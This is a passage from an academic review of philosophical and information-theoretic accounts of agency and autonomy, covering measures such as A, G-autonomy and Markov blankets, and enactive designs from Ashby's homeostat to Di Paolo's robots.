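Their definition is still weaker than the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, which require a system to regulate its behaviour by its own norms. The search selected rules under which patterns would reach their targets, and the resulting behaviour happens to preserve the patterns. Being shaped by a search doesn't in itself disqualify them, since natural selection shaped bacteria. But an assessor would still have to find out whether a pattern responds to its own condition. One test, as with the simulated robot's habits,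 would be to weaken a pattern where there are no obstacles and see whether it does anything to recover.

### Jaeger's case against algorithmic agents

A glider could be autopoietic in its grid without settling whether programs can have goals. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023), the biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that they can't, and that people should stop using the term "AI agent". His argument has four main steps:

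1. An agent sets goals of its own.
2. An organism can do this because it manufactures itself, which gives it the basic goal of continuing to exist.
3. An algorithm doesn't manufacture itself. People provide its instructions, data, objectives and computing environment.
4. An algorithm therefore always acts on behalf of someone else and isn't an agent.

Jaeger applies this to language models. Their output varies, but their developers gave them the objective of completing text. He thinks putting an algorithm in a robot wouldn't make it autonomous, and predicts that if anyone creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory. His argument is about where goals come from, so a program that outperformed people at every task wouldn't refute it.

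Anyone who holds a dynamical account of goals would reject the second step. The fourth step is also doubtful. A computer worm might keep copying itself for years after its author has died and everyone else wants to be rid of it. It would then no longer seem to act on anyone's behalf. Jaeger could reply that its instructions still came from a person, but a bacterium's genes also came from outside it. He needs to show instead that the worm doesn't maintain itself now, which is plausible because people make and run all the computers it uses.

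In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that organisms live in a "large world", where clues are ambiguous and most problems have no precise definition. Before an animal can solve a problem, it has to work out what matters, and this depends on its goals. An algorithm, they argue, operates in a "small world", where its programmers have already defined every problem and possible input. It does not have to work out what is relevant, because it has no stake in anything.

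The contrast between organisms and robots is less sharp than it looks. A bacterium can respond only to chemicals that affect its molecules, which it inherited from its ancestors. A robot's camera also limits it to certain inputs, but those inputs can come from a street that nobody described in advance. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the robot's programmers still decided what would count as success. That may be true, but this reply repeats the argument about goals, so the argument about relevance adds no independent support.

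Jaeger and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can fully capture relevance because the process is impredicative, meaning that goals, actions and opportunities help determine one another. But Mossio and colleagues' example of system F shows that impredicativity doesn't by itself rule out computation. Jaeger and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that being able to simulate a process doesn't make it a computation.

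### An autonomous Turing machine

Mario Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst reach the opposite conclusion in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems* (2018). They argue that a computational system can meet enactivists' own criteria for autonomy. These criteria are operational closure, also called organizational closure, and structural determinism, which means that a system's own structure determines how it changes.

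Their example is a physical Turing machine. The symbol under the head affects what the head does, and the head changes the symbols it will later read, so the activity of each depends on the other. The machine's structure also determines what it does with any symbol it reads. If closure and structural determinism are enough for autonomy, the machine is autonomous.

Structural determinism doesn't help to distinguish agents from other systems, since Maturana thought that every physical system had it. One could also object that a Turing machine isn't closed, because its head and tape don't produce each other. But neurons don't produce one another either, and enactivists have long treated the nervous system as closed. They would need a further requirement to count the nervous system as closed but not the Turing machine.

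The obvious requirement to add is precariousness. A Turing machine isn't precarious, since it can sit in a cupboard for years and still work when someone switches it on. Villalobos and Dewhurst suggest that engineers could design one that is. Ordinary computer memory provides part of what they would need, because most of it fades within a fraction of a second unless a circuit keeps rewriting it. Normally the circuit works whatever the memory contains. But if the memory held the only copy of the instructions for rewriting it, those instructions would disappear when the rewriting stopped, and the machine couldn't restart by itself.

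This computation would depend on its own activity to keep existing, like the recharging robot's learned program. Jaeger could again object that it doesn't make its own chips. But a bacterium doesn't make its own atoms, so he would need to explain why using ready-made chips is worse than using ready-made atoms. Rosen's distinction between causes gives him a good answer. Atoms are only material, whereas chips carry out the computation, and a bacterium makes the enzymes that carry out its reactions. This distinction would exclude every computer in use today, but not a computer that built and replaced its own chips.

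## Measuring autonomy and agency

People can argue indefinitely about whether relying on ready-made chips counts against a computer's autonomy more than relying on ready-made atoms counts against a bacterium's. Some researchers would rather calculate a score from a record of a system's states. Assessors might agree on the score even if they disagreed about what agency is.

### Predicting a system from its own state

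Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, start from the idea that an autonomous system determines its own future. They ask how much a system's present state reveals about its next state to someone who already knows what the environment has been doing. If S is the system's present state, S′ its next state and E the present state of the environment, the simplest version of their measure is:

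A = I(S′; S | E)

I stands for mutual information, and the bar means "given". For example, if a street lamp with a light sensor is on now, it will probably still be on in a minute. But someone who knows that it is dark outside can already predict this, so the lamp's own state adds no information and A is zero.

This works well if the system can't influence its environment. If the system fully controls its environment, conditioning on E hides the system's own contribution, so Bertschinger and colleagues use A* = I(S′; S) instead.

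*The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) uses a further quantity, nC = I(S′; E | S), which is the new information that the environment supplies. When it is zero, the system is informationally closed, meaning its own state already predicts whatever influence the environment has on it.

Three very simple systems show how these measures behave. Each system is a single bit, 0 or 1. So is the environment, which takes a new random value at every step. The clock flips at every step, and the follower copies the environment. The mixer's next state is S XOR E, so it flips if E is 1 and stays the same if E is 0. If S and E are independent and each value is equally likely, the scores in bits are:

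| System | Next state | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | The opposite of S | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follower | E | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixer | S XOR E | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The follower's scores seem right, since its surroundings determine everything it does. The mixer is harder to interpret. Someone who knows only S, or only E, can only guess its next state, but someone who knows both can predict it with certainty. The conditional measure gives the system the maximum score for this joint effect. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that such cases remain a problem, because neither the system nor the environment causes the result alone.

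The clock scores 1 bit, the maximum for a one-bit system, even though it doesn't make or repair any of its parts. A coin lying on a table also scores 1 bit if nobody knows in advance which side is up, because its present state fully predicts its next one. In a 2009 summary of the work, Bertschinger reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory, and the coin is an extreme example of it. A system can score highly by carrying information forward, whether or not it produces itself.

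Scores also rise with the number of states an assessor distinguishes. A clock with 60 positions scores log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. We would learn little from comparing its score with a bacterium's unless the two descriptions were equally detailed.

### Who is driving whom?

Suppose the clock's environment is a second clock that always shows the same bit as the first. Anyone who can see the second clock can predict the first one's next state, so A falls from 1 to 0, although nothing inside the first clock has changed. A* is still 1. We can't tell from the record which clock drives the other.

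Bertschinger and colleagues therefore define a causal version of their measure for cases where the assessor knows how the system and its environment affect each other. In this example, the assessor could set the second clock by hand. If the first clock carried on as before, its own state would determine its next one, and its causal score would be 1 bit. If it followed the second clock, its score would be 0.

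Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, developed a version for continuous measurements, such as position or temperature. It uses Granger causality, a statistical method that treats one variable as influencing another if it improves predictions of it. An assessor predicts a variable X from the past of its environment, and then from the past of both the environment and X itself. For a single variable, the G-autonomy of X is:

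ln(variance of the errors without X's past ÷ variance of the errors with it)

If including X's past reduces the error variance from 4 to 1, the G-autonomy is ln 4, or about 1.39. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009) relates this method to information theory for variables with a bell-shaped distribution. For such variables, a G-autonomy of ln 4 corresponds to an A of 1 bit.

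The two measures can disagree for other variables, because the standard Granger method uses linear prediction. The mixer gets a G-autonomy of zero, since no weighted sum of S and E helps to predict S XOR E. The clock's score rises to infinity, because its past removes all the prediction error and the assessor then divides by zero.

Seth tested G-autonomy in a simulation of predation and found that evolutionary adaptation increased it in the simulated animals. But other things can increase it too, as the clock example shows.

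The problem of the two clocks also arises for G-autonomy. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) describes an autonomous variable that loses its G-autonomy when someone adds an exact duplicate of it to the data. The proposed remedy is to score the two variables together, which works only if the assessor knows which variables belong together.

### Letting the scores draw the boundary

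Krakauer and colleagues hope to automate this choice with a procedure that would let visitors to another planet identify individuals without knowing what life there looks like. The visitors would start with a few variables and keep adding more. If an addition increases autonomy and reduces nC, they have reason to think it belongs to the individual. If it doesn't increase autonomy, they have needlessly included part of the environment.

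The procedure allows for degrees of individuality and for individuals inside other individuals, such as ants in a colony. A description of an animal's muscles should predict its behaviour better if it also includes the animal's metabolism, but probably not if it includes another animal's legs.

The follower is a problem for this procedure. If we add its random environment to the system, the pair's present state predicts one bit of its next state, because the follower is about to copy E. A* rises from 0 to 1, and nC falls from 1 to 0 because no environment is left outside. The same test would group a thermometer with the air whose temperature it shows. Krakauer and colleagues could reply that the pair scores only 1 of a possible 2 bits, so its individuality is modest. But the pair still scores higher than the follower alone.

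They acknowledge that their approach "forfeits mechanism" in exchange for generality. They leave it to biologists to explain how membranes and immune systems physically hold an individual together. But an assessor using an account based on self-production mainly needs that physical explanation.

In *Dynamical independence*, Barnett and Seth (2021) address the related problem of choosing a level of description. They look for large-scale processes that behave like dynamical systems in their own right, with laws distinct from those of their small-scale parts. In the Game of Life, for example, a glider's position and direction on an otherwise empty grid are enough to predict where it will be in eight steps, without any record of individual cells. The method could help an assessor find a useful level of description, but not everything it finds will be an agent. A planet's orbit, for instance,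 is similarly predictable without a record of the planet's atoms.

### Ninety-seven ways to follow a path

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared many of these measures on simulated agents that had evolved to follow a path and turn at signs. Each agent had a small neural network with up to four hidden units between its sensors and motors. Evolution could change how the units were connected and what each one did.

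She ran 50 evolutions under each of three conditions. In the first, one sign always meant left and the other always meant right. In the second, the meanings of the two signs changed from trial to trial, so an agent could benefit from learning and remembering them. The third was similar but used four signs. In total, 97 agents could complete every path, with 50 from the first condition, 31 from the second and 16 from the third.

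Albantakis calculated A using the last four sensor readings in place of the environment. A was close to zero in the simplest condition and about 1 bit in the other two. She thinks the bit in the condition with two changing signs was probably the agent's memory of which sign meant left. Agents in the same condition had almost the same A, although some had networks with loops between hidden units and others passed signals mainly in one direction.

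She then calculated a causal version by putting the networks into every possible state, including those that never occurred during the task. This score varied considerably within each condition. The score from observed activity therefore seems to reflect what the task required, while the score from interventions also reflects how each agent performed the task. This supports Barandiaran and colleagues' claim that an assessor must examine a system's internal workings.

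Albantakis also measured how much the hidden units contributed to causing the agents' movements, which didn't correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. Her results give an assessor little reason to expect one number to capture self-determination, separation from the environment and control over action.

None of these agents had to keep its own network in existence, and none of the scores would have shown this. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's semantic information does at least depend on a system's survival. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) proposes further information measures of self-determination and illustrates them with a toy experiment in the Game of Life.

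### Markov blankets and the free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a more ambitious account, meant to cover both a system's boundary and its persistence. He describes the boundary as a Markov blanket, a notion the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for networks of variables. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates two other sets, so once we know the blanket's state, we can learn nothing more about one set by observing the other.

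In a bacterium, the blanket might consist of its receptors and the motors that turn its flagella. The receptors are sensory states, which the outside affects, and the motors are active states, through which the bacterium affects the outside. If b is the state of the blanket, the condition is:

I(inside; outside | b) = 0

The free energy principle concerns how such a system persists. A living bacterium occupies only a small range of its possible states, so it must avoid sensory states that would be very improbable for a bacterium of its kind. The surprisal of a sensory state s is −ln p(s), which is high when s is improbable. Free energy is:

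F = −ln p(s) + D

The system's internal states encode a guess about the outside, and D measures how much that guess differs from the best guess given s. D can't be negative, so F is never lower than the surprisal.

Suppose a bacterium lives in a dish with a warm side and a cold side. It usually stays warm, so a model of it assigns warm readings a probability of 0.9 and cold readings 0.1. After a cold reading, the best guess is a 90% chance that it is on the cold side.

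| Situation | Surprisal | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold reading, internal states encode a 50% chance of the cold side | 2.30 | 0.51 | 2.81 |
| Cold reading, internal states encode the best guess | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Warm reading, internal states encode the best guess | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

Better perception reduces F from 2.81 to 2.30, but the bacterium has to move to reduce it further. Friston calls this combination of perception and action active inference. Under the principle, we can describe a persisting system as if it were reducing F, so the bacterium doesn't need to do any calculations.

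If this worked as an account of agency, it would locate the boundary and explain why the bacterium acts. It would also replace the claim that the bacterium ought to stay warm with a measurable fact about how often bacteria are warm.

The main objection is that the description fits too many things. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that pendulums, power grids and candles may also have the kind of steady-state description the principle uses. A thermostat's sensor and switch can statistically separate its circuit from the room, but the thermostat made neither part. A blanket is a pattern of probabilities, and that pattern can be the same whether the system or a factory produces the boundary.

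Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a related objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a researcher's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries. Adding or removing variables in the model can change a Pearl blanket without changing the system, so researchers need further assumptions to treat it as a physical boundary.

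The sensors and motors of Albantakis's agents form a Markov blanket in Pearl's sense, but she says they don't form one in Friston's, because the agents don't organize themselves. Friston's stricter sense answers part of the objection, but an assessor who uses it has to establish self-organization as well as the blanket.

Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues offered a different defence in *The Markov blankets of life* (2018). They accept that coupled pendulums have blankets, but they distinguish "mere" active inference from adaptive active inference. A pendulum responds only to its present state, whereas an adaptive system's behaviour depends on the likely consequences of different actions. In their view, an autonomous system can change how it and its environment influence each other. This is close to the interactional asymmetry that Barandiaran and colleagues require.

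The distinction excludes pendulums, but it doesn't restore the requirement of self-production. A robot that plans several moves ahead would be adaptive in this sense even if it never made or repaired any of its parts.

Other defenders treat the free energy principle as a mathematical principle, like the principle of least action in mechanics. Mechanics describes both bicycles and bacteria, and nobody rejects it for that reason. This is a reasonable defence, but those who adopt it can no longer claim to have found a criterion for agency.

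### Agency as the best available description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought looking for agency inside a system was a mistake. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described three ways to predict what something will do. We can use the laws of physics, assume that it will work as designed, or assume that it will do what is rational given its beliefs and desires. The last of these, the intentional stance, is often the only practical way to predict a chess program's moves.

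We could take the intentional stance towards anything. Dennett's example was treating a lectern as if it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we knew that already. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the stance lets us make reliable predictions that we couldn't practically make another way. He thought the patterns that make these predictions possible are real, so his view doesn't let observers call anything they like an agent.

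Dennett also rejected the distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality. In his view, natural selection shaped people to preserve their genes, so human purposes are no less derived than those of a robot we build to protect us. Organizational theorists can accept this history and reply that a living person is precarious now, while the robot may not be. Dennett would ask whether knowing if the robot is precarious helps us predict its aims. If it doesn't, the two sides disagree about what an account of agency should explain.

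Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a device by how its inputs lead to outputs, and an agent by what it tries to optimise. An assessor assigns a starting probability to each kind of description and uses Bayes' rule to update it as they observe the system's behaviour. Orseau and colleagues demonstrated the method on the paths of objects in a simple grid world.

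For example, suppose an object makes ten moves towards a lamp. The agent description gives each move a probability of 0.9, while the device descriptions give it 0.25. The evidence then favours the agent description by (0.9 ÷ 0.25)¹⁰, or about 366,000 to 1. An assessor who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the agent description would end with odds of about 366 to 1 in favour.

The result could have been different if the assessor had included a device that always moves north-east, and the lamp happened to be in that direction. Both descriptions would predict the moves well, and the device might be simpler. Moving the lamp would help distinguish them, just as a gazelle's change of direction shows what a cheetah is chasing.

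This is one of the few proposals that specify both the evidence and the calculation, and assessors who share starting assumptions will reach the same verdict. But it relies only on behaviour, so a guided missile could score as well as the cheetah.

Abel and colleagues take observer-relativity further, since they think every verdict on agency depends on a reference frame. Autonomy scores can also depend on the choice of frame. In the one-bit systems, counting the environment as part of the follower changes A* from 0 to 1, although nothing physical has changed.

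The scores depend on a frame of reference, but this doesn't make them arbitrary. Speed does too, and engineers still agree about how fast a train is moving relative to the track. But assessors of agency often lack an obvious reason to choose one frame, as engineers have for choosing the track. A self-produced boundary can give them a reason when they ask whether a system maintains itself, but not when they only want to predict a missile's path.

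### Potter and Mitchell's eight criteria

In contrast, Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, aim to show that organisms themselves cause things to happen. They defend this claim against three rival views: that the smallest physical particles do all the causing, that a part of the organism does it, such as a particular brain state, and that the environment determines everything the organism does. To overcome all three, they propose eight criteria, which the following table applies to a mechanical clock.

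| Criterion | What it requires | Does a clock meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A physical boundary, and a state out of equilibrium with the surroundings | Partly, while its spring is wound |
| Persistence | Continuing to exist over time | Yes, but passively, like a rock |
| Endogenous activity | Activity that starts inside the system and isn't just a response | Yes, until the spring runs down |
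| Holistic integration | Parts that work together so closely that no subset accounts for what the whole does | To a small degree |
| Low-level indeterminacy | Microscopic physics that leaves some outcomes open | As much as other physical objects |
| Multiple realisability | Higher-level states that many microscopic arrangements could produce | Yes, countless arrangements of atoms can show noon |
| Historicity | Present behaviour that depends on the system's past | Hardly, since it doesn't learn |
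| Agent-level normativity | Standards that belong to the system as a whole | No, its owner wants the right time |

The clock meets several criteria but lacks norms of its own, so this list does better than a single predictability score. It also separates features that other accounts tend to combine. For example, Potter and Mitchell distinguish between being insulated from the environment and initiating activity. A cell membrane keeps out many outside influences, but the cell could still react mechanically to those that get in. Potter and Mitchell therefore also look for activity that the environment doesn't start, such as the rhythms that nerve circuits generate for walking and swimming. They report that in human brain scans, task-specific activity is typically only 1–2% of the background activity in the relevant areas.

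Potter and Mitchell treat each criterion as necessary for an agent to be a cause, but also as a matter of degree, so an assessor would need to know how much of each is enough. A bacterium and a person might have very different profiles, and the list doesn't provide weights for comparing them.

Low-level indeterminacy seems especially hard to use as a criterion. If it requires physical outcomes that aren't determined in advance, assessors can't easily test for it in a bacterium. It would also exclude any simulated pattern that follows deterministic rules, however well the pattern maintained itself. Many philosophers believe people could act freely in a deterministic universe, so they would reject the requirement even for humans.

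### Signatures that experiments could contradict

López-Díaz and Gershenson want claims about agency to be testable in a laboratory. They distinguish four conditions that other accounts often combine:

- **Autonomy:** the system regenerates the constraints that keep it going.
- **Goal-directedness:** it tends towards states that help it remain viable.
- **Agency:** it changes its dealings with the environment by using internal processes that anticipate possible futures.
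- **Open-endedness:** it can also change which features of the environment matter to it and what actions are available.

To test whether a system's constraints form a closed network, an assessor would follow six steps:

1. Declare the phenomenon, timescale, boundary and measure of viability.
2. Separate the constraints from the faster processes they channel.
3. Draw a graph of what produces, repairs or regulates what, including anything supplied from outside.
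4. Disturb each constraint and check for the specific effect that the graph predicts, while controlling for general damage.
5. Interrupt a constraint and see whether the system restores it, replaces it or finds a way round it.
6. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable boundaries, timescales and ways of dividing up the system.

This procedure improves on just looking for a loop. The controls in the fourth step address the problem that almost everything stops when a cell dies. The last step will show whether the result holds under a different frame, though a frame is still needed.

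López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose six measurable signatures.

| Signature | What it estimates | Why a high score isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic closure | How far the system makes the structures that turn signals into responses | The system may maintain itself without anticipating anything |
| Measurement–control complementarity | How well sensing predicts later action, and action predicts later sensing | Engineered control systems can do this too |
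| Anticipatory modulation | Whether internal states that anticipate the future guide action | Someone else may have made the structures involved |
| Affordance reconstruction | How often the system develops new ways to sense and act | The changes may come from instability |
| Syntactic open-endedness | Whether novelty keeps exceeding what a fixed description could generate | Novelty alone isn't agency |
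| Viability-corrected skill acquisition | How efficiently the system learns while remaining viable | People may have set all the tasks |

Semantic closure is the easiest to calculate. López-Díaz and Gershenson use the term "interpreters" for the structures that connect signals to responses. An assessor weights each interpreter by its importance to the system's viability, then adds the weights of those that work and that the system itself maintains. The index is this sum divided by the total weight of all interpreters.

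Suppose a bacterium has a receptor, a relay protein and a motor switch, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If it makes all three and they all work, the index is 10 ÷ 10 = 1. If an experimenter has to keep supplying the receptor, the index falls to (3 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.5. An ordinary robot with equally useful parts scores 0 because it makes none of its parts.

The index still depends on where the assessor draws the system's boundary. If the assessor treats the robot and the factory that maintains it as one system, the score could rise to 1. López-Díaz and Gershenson also suggest reporting the strength of evidence for each constraint separately, which would show the basis for such a score.

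Complementarity adds two conditional mutual informations and halves the result. In simplified notation, with sensing s, action a, internal states i, viability v, and primes for later values, it is:

½ [I(s; a′ | i, v) + I(a; s′ | i, v)]

This has some of the same weaknesses as the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues, which is why López-Díaz and Gershenson want interventions as well.

In their test for anticipation, an assessor first checks whether a suspected internal process improves predictions of how well the system will do. The assessor then disrupts that process and compares the effect with that of similar damage elsewhere in the system.

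The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell without a nervous system, would be a good subject. Rhythmic changes in its calcium levels may help it coordinate its movements. Suppose that including these rhythms in a model reduces the error in predicting the mould's viability from 0.40 to 0.25. Suppose also that disrupting them reduces the mould's rate of finding food from 80% to 50%, while equally severe damage elsewhere reduces it only to 75%. The predictive gain is 0.15, and the specific effect of the disruption is the 25-percentage-point difference between the two kinds of damage.

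López-Díaz and Gershenson require both. A process might predict the system's future without influencing it, or influence it without anticipating anything.

López-Díaz and Gershenson describe only one of the six signatures, syntactic open-endedness, as already tested, in separate work that López-Díaz and colleagues published in 2026, and they present the remaining formulas as first approximations. Syntactic open-endedness measures the persistence of novelty, so the 2026 work can't show whether the other five signatures detect agency. The closest evidence comes from Albantakis's 97 agents, where related information measures often reflected the demands of the task rather than the agents' internal organization.

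They also predict, but do not measure, how several systems would score. Synthetic vesicles that grow and reproduce should have low semantic closure and weak anticipation, while *Physarum* should show stronger links between sensing and action. Xenobots, which researchers build from living cells, are a test of whether a group of cells can reorganise its own ways of sensing and acting.

Some results would count against their claims. If disrupting a supposed anticipatory process had no specific effect on adaptive action, the claim that the process guided that action would be wrong. If systems they classify as strongly agentive only adjusted settings within a fixed arrangement of sensors and controls, their account of anticipation would be hard to defend.

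Other tests are less decisive. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that the metrics would be too permissive if they scored the vesicles as strongly agentive. But someone could accept the metrics and conclude that vesicles are agents. Ruling this out requires a prior judgement about vesicles. Most measuring instruments start from such judgements, since people knew that boiling water was hotter than ice before they had thermometers. But people agree much less about which systems are agents than they did about water and ice.

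## Designing agents from biological autonomy

Engineers can also approach agency by trying to build an agent, starting with what organisms have and robots lack. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) turned the organizational account into advice for doing this. They mainly wanted better models of natural minds and accepted that engineers who only need useful machines might not need their advice.

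### Why a body isn't enough

In the late 1980s, Rodney Brooks and others began to build robots that reacted directly to their surroundings instead of consulting a detailed internal map. Such a robot's movements change what it senses, which in turn changes how it moves. Froese and Ziemke think this sensorimotor loop makes robots more robust and flexible, and is necessary for purposeful behaviour. But they deny that it is enough to make anything matter to the robot.

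Froese and Ziemke borrow Hans Jonas's example of a torpedo that steers towards its target. The torpedo senses, moves and corrects its course, but it exists whether or not it does any of this. They call this "being by being". An organism exists only as long as it stays active, which they call "being by doing".

Some roboticists have tried to give robots motives. Domenico Parisi described a robot with two extra inputs, one for hunger and one for thirst. Froese and Ziemke reply that the inputs only complicate the path from sensors to motors, and that it takes an observer to connect them with hunger and thirst. The point about the observer is a little hasty, since biologists also have to work out which of an animal's neurons signal hunger. A better reason to doubt that the robot is thirsty is that nothing happens to it if it never drinks.

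Paul Bourgine and John Stewart proposed that a system is cognitive if its sensations trigger actions in a way that satisfies a viability constraint. Their example was a robot that roams a table top and must neither stand still nor fall off. Froese and Ziemke imagine an experimenter adding a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table. Under this definition, the robot would stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, even though crossing made no difference to it. The edge of the table is a less arbitrary limit, because a fall might break the robot, but the rule against standing still is as arbitrary as the rule about the middle.

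The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought things could matter to a machine as they do to us only if its program included a detailed model of a body and motivations like ours, and he considered programming such a model hopeless. Froese and Ziemke answer that builders need to find the minimal conditions under which anything could matter to a system, and then meet those conditions in a system simple enough to build and analyse. On their view, this doesn't require copying a human body.

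They take the main condition from Jonas, who thought that concern begins with precarious self-production. They concede that this claim isn't logically necessary, and suggest judging it by how coherent a theory it makes possible. An engineer who builds on it therefore relies on a contested premise.

### Two design principles

Froese and Ziemke propose two principles for what they call enactive AI:

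1. The system must generate its own identity as a system, at some level of description.
2. The system must actively regulate its sensorimotor interaction in relation to a viability constraint.

The two requirements correspond to constitutive autonomy and to adaptivity, the capacity to counter dangerous tendencies before they become fatal. The first includes the phrase "at some level of description" because a system may look inert under one description and self-producing under another. The term "viability constraint" is deliberately left vague. An experimenter may set the constraint to study regulation by itself, but in a full agent it has to come from the identity the system generates.

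Froese and Ziemke call generating an identity the "hard problem of enactive AI", because it seems to rule out the usual ways of making a robot. If engineers specify the robot, they determine its identity. Evolutionary algorithms don't avoid this, since someone has to define the individuals before selection can start. Builders would instead have to design surroundings in which an agent forms itself and then behaves as they want, which Froese and Ziemke call the problem of engineering second-order emergence. A search that adjusts the rules of a whole simulated world, like the one that found obstacle-avoiding patterns in Lenia, comes closer to doing this than one that only adjusts a robot's controller.

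The following table gives examples of the six kinds of system they distinguish. An expert system is a program that answers specialist questions using stored rules.

| How the system exists | Little interaction | A sensorimotor loop | A loop that the system regulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| It remains the same system when inactive | Expert systems | Most mobile robots | Light-seeking robots with self-stabilising neurons |
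| It exists only through its own activity | A simulated cell that repairs its membrane | A simulated cell that also moves towards its raw material | Nobody had made one by 2009 |

Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki made the moving cell by adding three rules to the 1974 computer model of autopoiesis. Free links could insert themselves into the membrane, links at a right-angled corner could drop out, and bonded links could shift without breaking the chain. The cell began to drift at random. When one side of its world had more substrate, the cell moved toward that side because its membrane broke and healed more often on the opposite side.

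The cell is a good small example of designing conditions instead of behaviour, because nobody programmed it to seek substrate. The programmers supply the catalyst and the laws of its chemistry, and the cell produces and repairs its own membrane, but it cannot control its movement. When links dropped out more often, the cell became rounder, and rounder cells followed the substrate faster. Froese and Ziemke therefore ask whether a future cell could adjust by itself how often its links drop out.

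Froese and Ziemke also expect self-production to have a practical benefit. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room but can't repair its own switch. A self-producing system maintains its whole organization, including the mechanism that does the regulating, so it should be robust in ways that an ordinary control system isn't. But such a machine would fall apart if it ran out of power, which they acknowledge engineers usually want to avoid.

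### Ashby's homeostat

In the late 1940s, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, an early machine that reorganized itself. It had four connected units, each with a needle that could swing to either side. Each needle's position affected the currents that moved the others, so a disturbance to one unit spread to the rest. If a needle swung beyond a fixed limit, a switch moved that unit to another of 25 connection settings, which Ashby had chosen at random. The switch kept changing the setting until the needle stayed within its limits.

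Ashby called this ultrastability. An ordinary stable system returns to balance after a disturbance, while an ultrastable system can also change its own connections until it finds a balance it can return to.

The four switches had 25⁴ = 390,625 possible combinations of settings. Ashby could reverse a connection by hand, so that a current that had steadied a needle now pushed it further out. The switches would then step until the machine reached a new stable arrangement, even though no part of the machine represented the fault.

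Froese and Ziemke regard Ashby's work as early evidence that behaviour can look intelligent without an equally intelligent mechanism behind it. They also discuss David Kirsh's objection that the same failure can require different repairs in different situations, so a mechanism that registers only the failure doesn't have enough information to choose a repair. The homeostat finds a repair by trial and error, which becomes very slow in larger machines. If 20 connections each had a 50% chance of being right, and all had to be right at once, a random search would take about a million trials on average. Ashby recognised the problem and argued that large systems need to adapt part by part.

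The homeostat reorganizes itself, but Ashby supplied its parts, its power and the limits that trigger its switches. It also acts only after a needle has crossed a limit, whereas adaptivity requires a system to act beforehand. It can wait because crossing the limit does it no harm.

### Robots with their eyes swapped

People who wear goggles that distort their vision are clumsy at first but eventually adapt. Using Ashby's ideas, the psychologist James Taylor proposed that the goggles destabilise systems inside the person, which keep changing until they are stable again. Di Paolo modelled this process in 2000 with simulated robots.

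Each robot had a light sensor on the left and one on the right. Lights appeared one at a time, and the robot had to approach each one before it disappeared. Whenever a neuron's firing rate left its allowed range, a rule changed the strength of the neuron's incoming connections. An evolutionary algorithm set the rules and selected robots both for approaching lights and for keeping their neurons within range.

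Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors. To see the effect, consider a simplified robot with invented numbers. It turns left by w(L − R), where L and R are the readings of its two sensors and w is a connection strength. If w is 1 and a light on the left gives L = 0.8 and R = 0.2, the robot turns 0.6 to the left, towards the light. With the sensors swapped, the same light gives L = 0.2 and R = 0.8, so the turn is −0.6, away from the light. To approach lights again, the robot would have to change w to −1, but it has no signal that its sensors are the wrong way round.

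Di Paolo's robots also moved away from the lights at first. This pushed their neurons out of range, which changed the connections. Evolution had selected for stable firing and approaching lights together, so in some robots the two had become linked. These robots regained stable firing with connections that also sent them towards the lights. They could also recover from several other disruptions that had not occurred during their evolution.

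This result is impressive because Di Paolo had not selected the robots for their ability to recover. But stable neurons produce useful behaviour largely by luck. Suppose a neuron has to fire at between 20% and 80% of its maximum rate. If the robot wanders into the dark and the rate falls to 10%, the neuron's connections might change until the rate returns to 50%, even though the robot is still lost in the dark. Froese and Ziemke say that later models have reduced this problem but that nobody can fully remove it as long as the limits come from outside.

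Too much activity can kill a real neuron, but a simulated one can exceed its firing limits and stay at its maximum rate forever without harm. So the robots do regulate themselves, but by limits that Di Paolo supplied, along with the body and the network.

A good defence of such models draws on Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno, who argued that even in an organism, the mechanism that detects and corrects dangerous tendencies must be partly separate from the metabolism it protects. If they are right, researchers can learn something by studying regulation alone, as long as they don't mistake it for a complete agent.

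Regulation doesn't require connections that change. Eduardo Izquierdo and Inman Harvey evolved a simulated robot with fixed connections that could learn whether food lay up or down a temperature gradient, and relearn this when conditions changed. One slowly changing neuron seemed to track which kind of environment the robot was in, so someone looking for rewiring as a sign of regulation would have missed it.

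### Robots that eat and robots that tear

Chris Melhuish and colleagues built EcoBot-II, a robot that gets its energy from raw organic matter. Microbes in its fuel cells break the matter down and generate electricity. The team ultimately wanted a robot that recharges only by interacting with its environment and uses more energy in total on its tasks than it had at the start.

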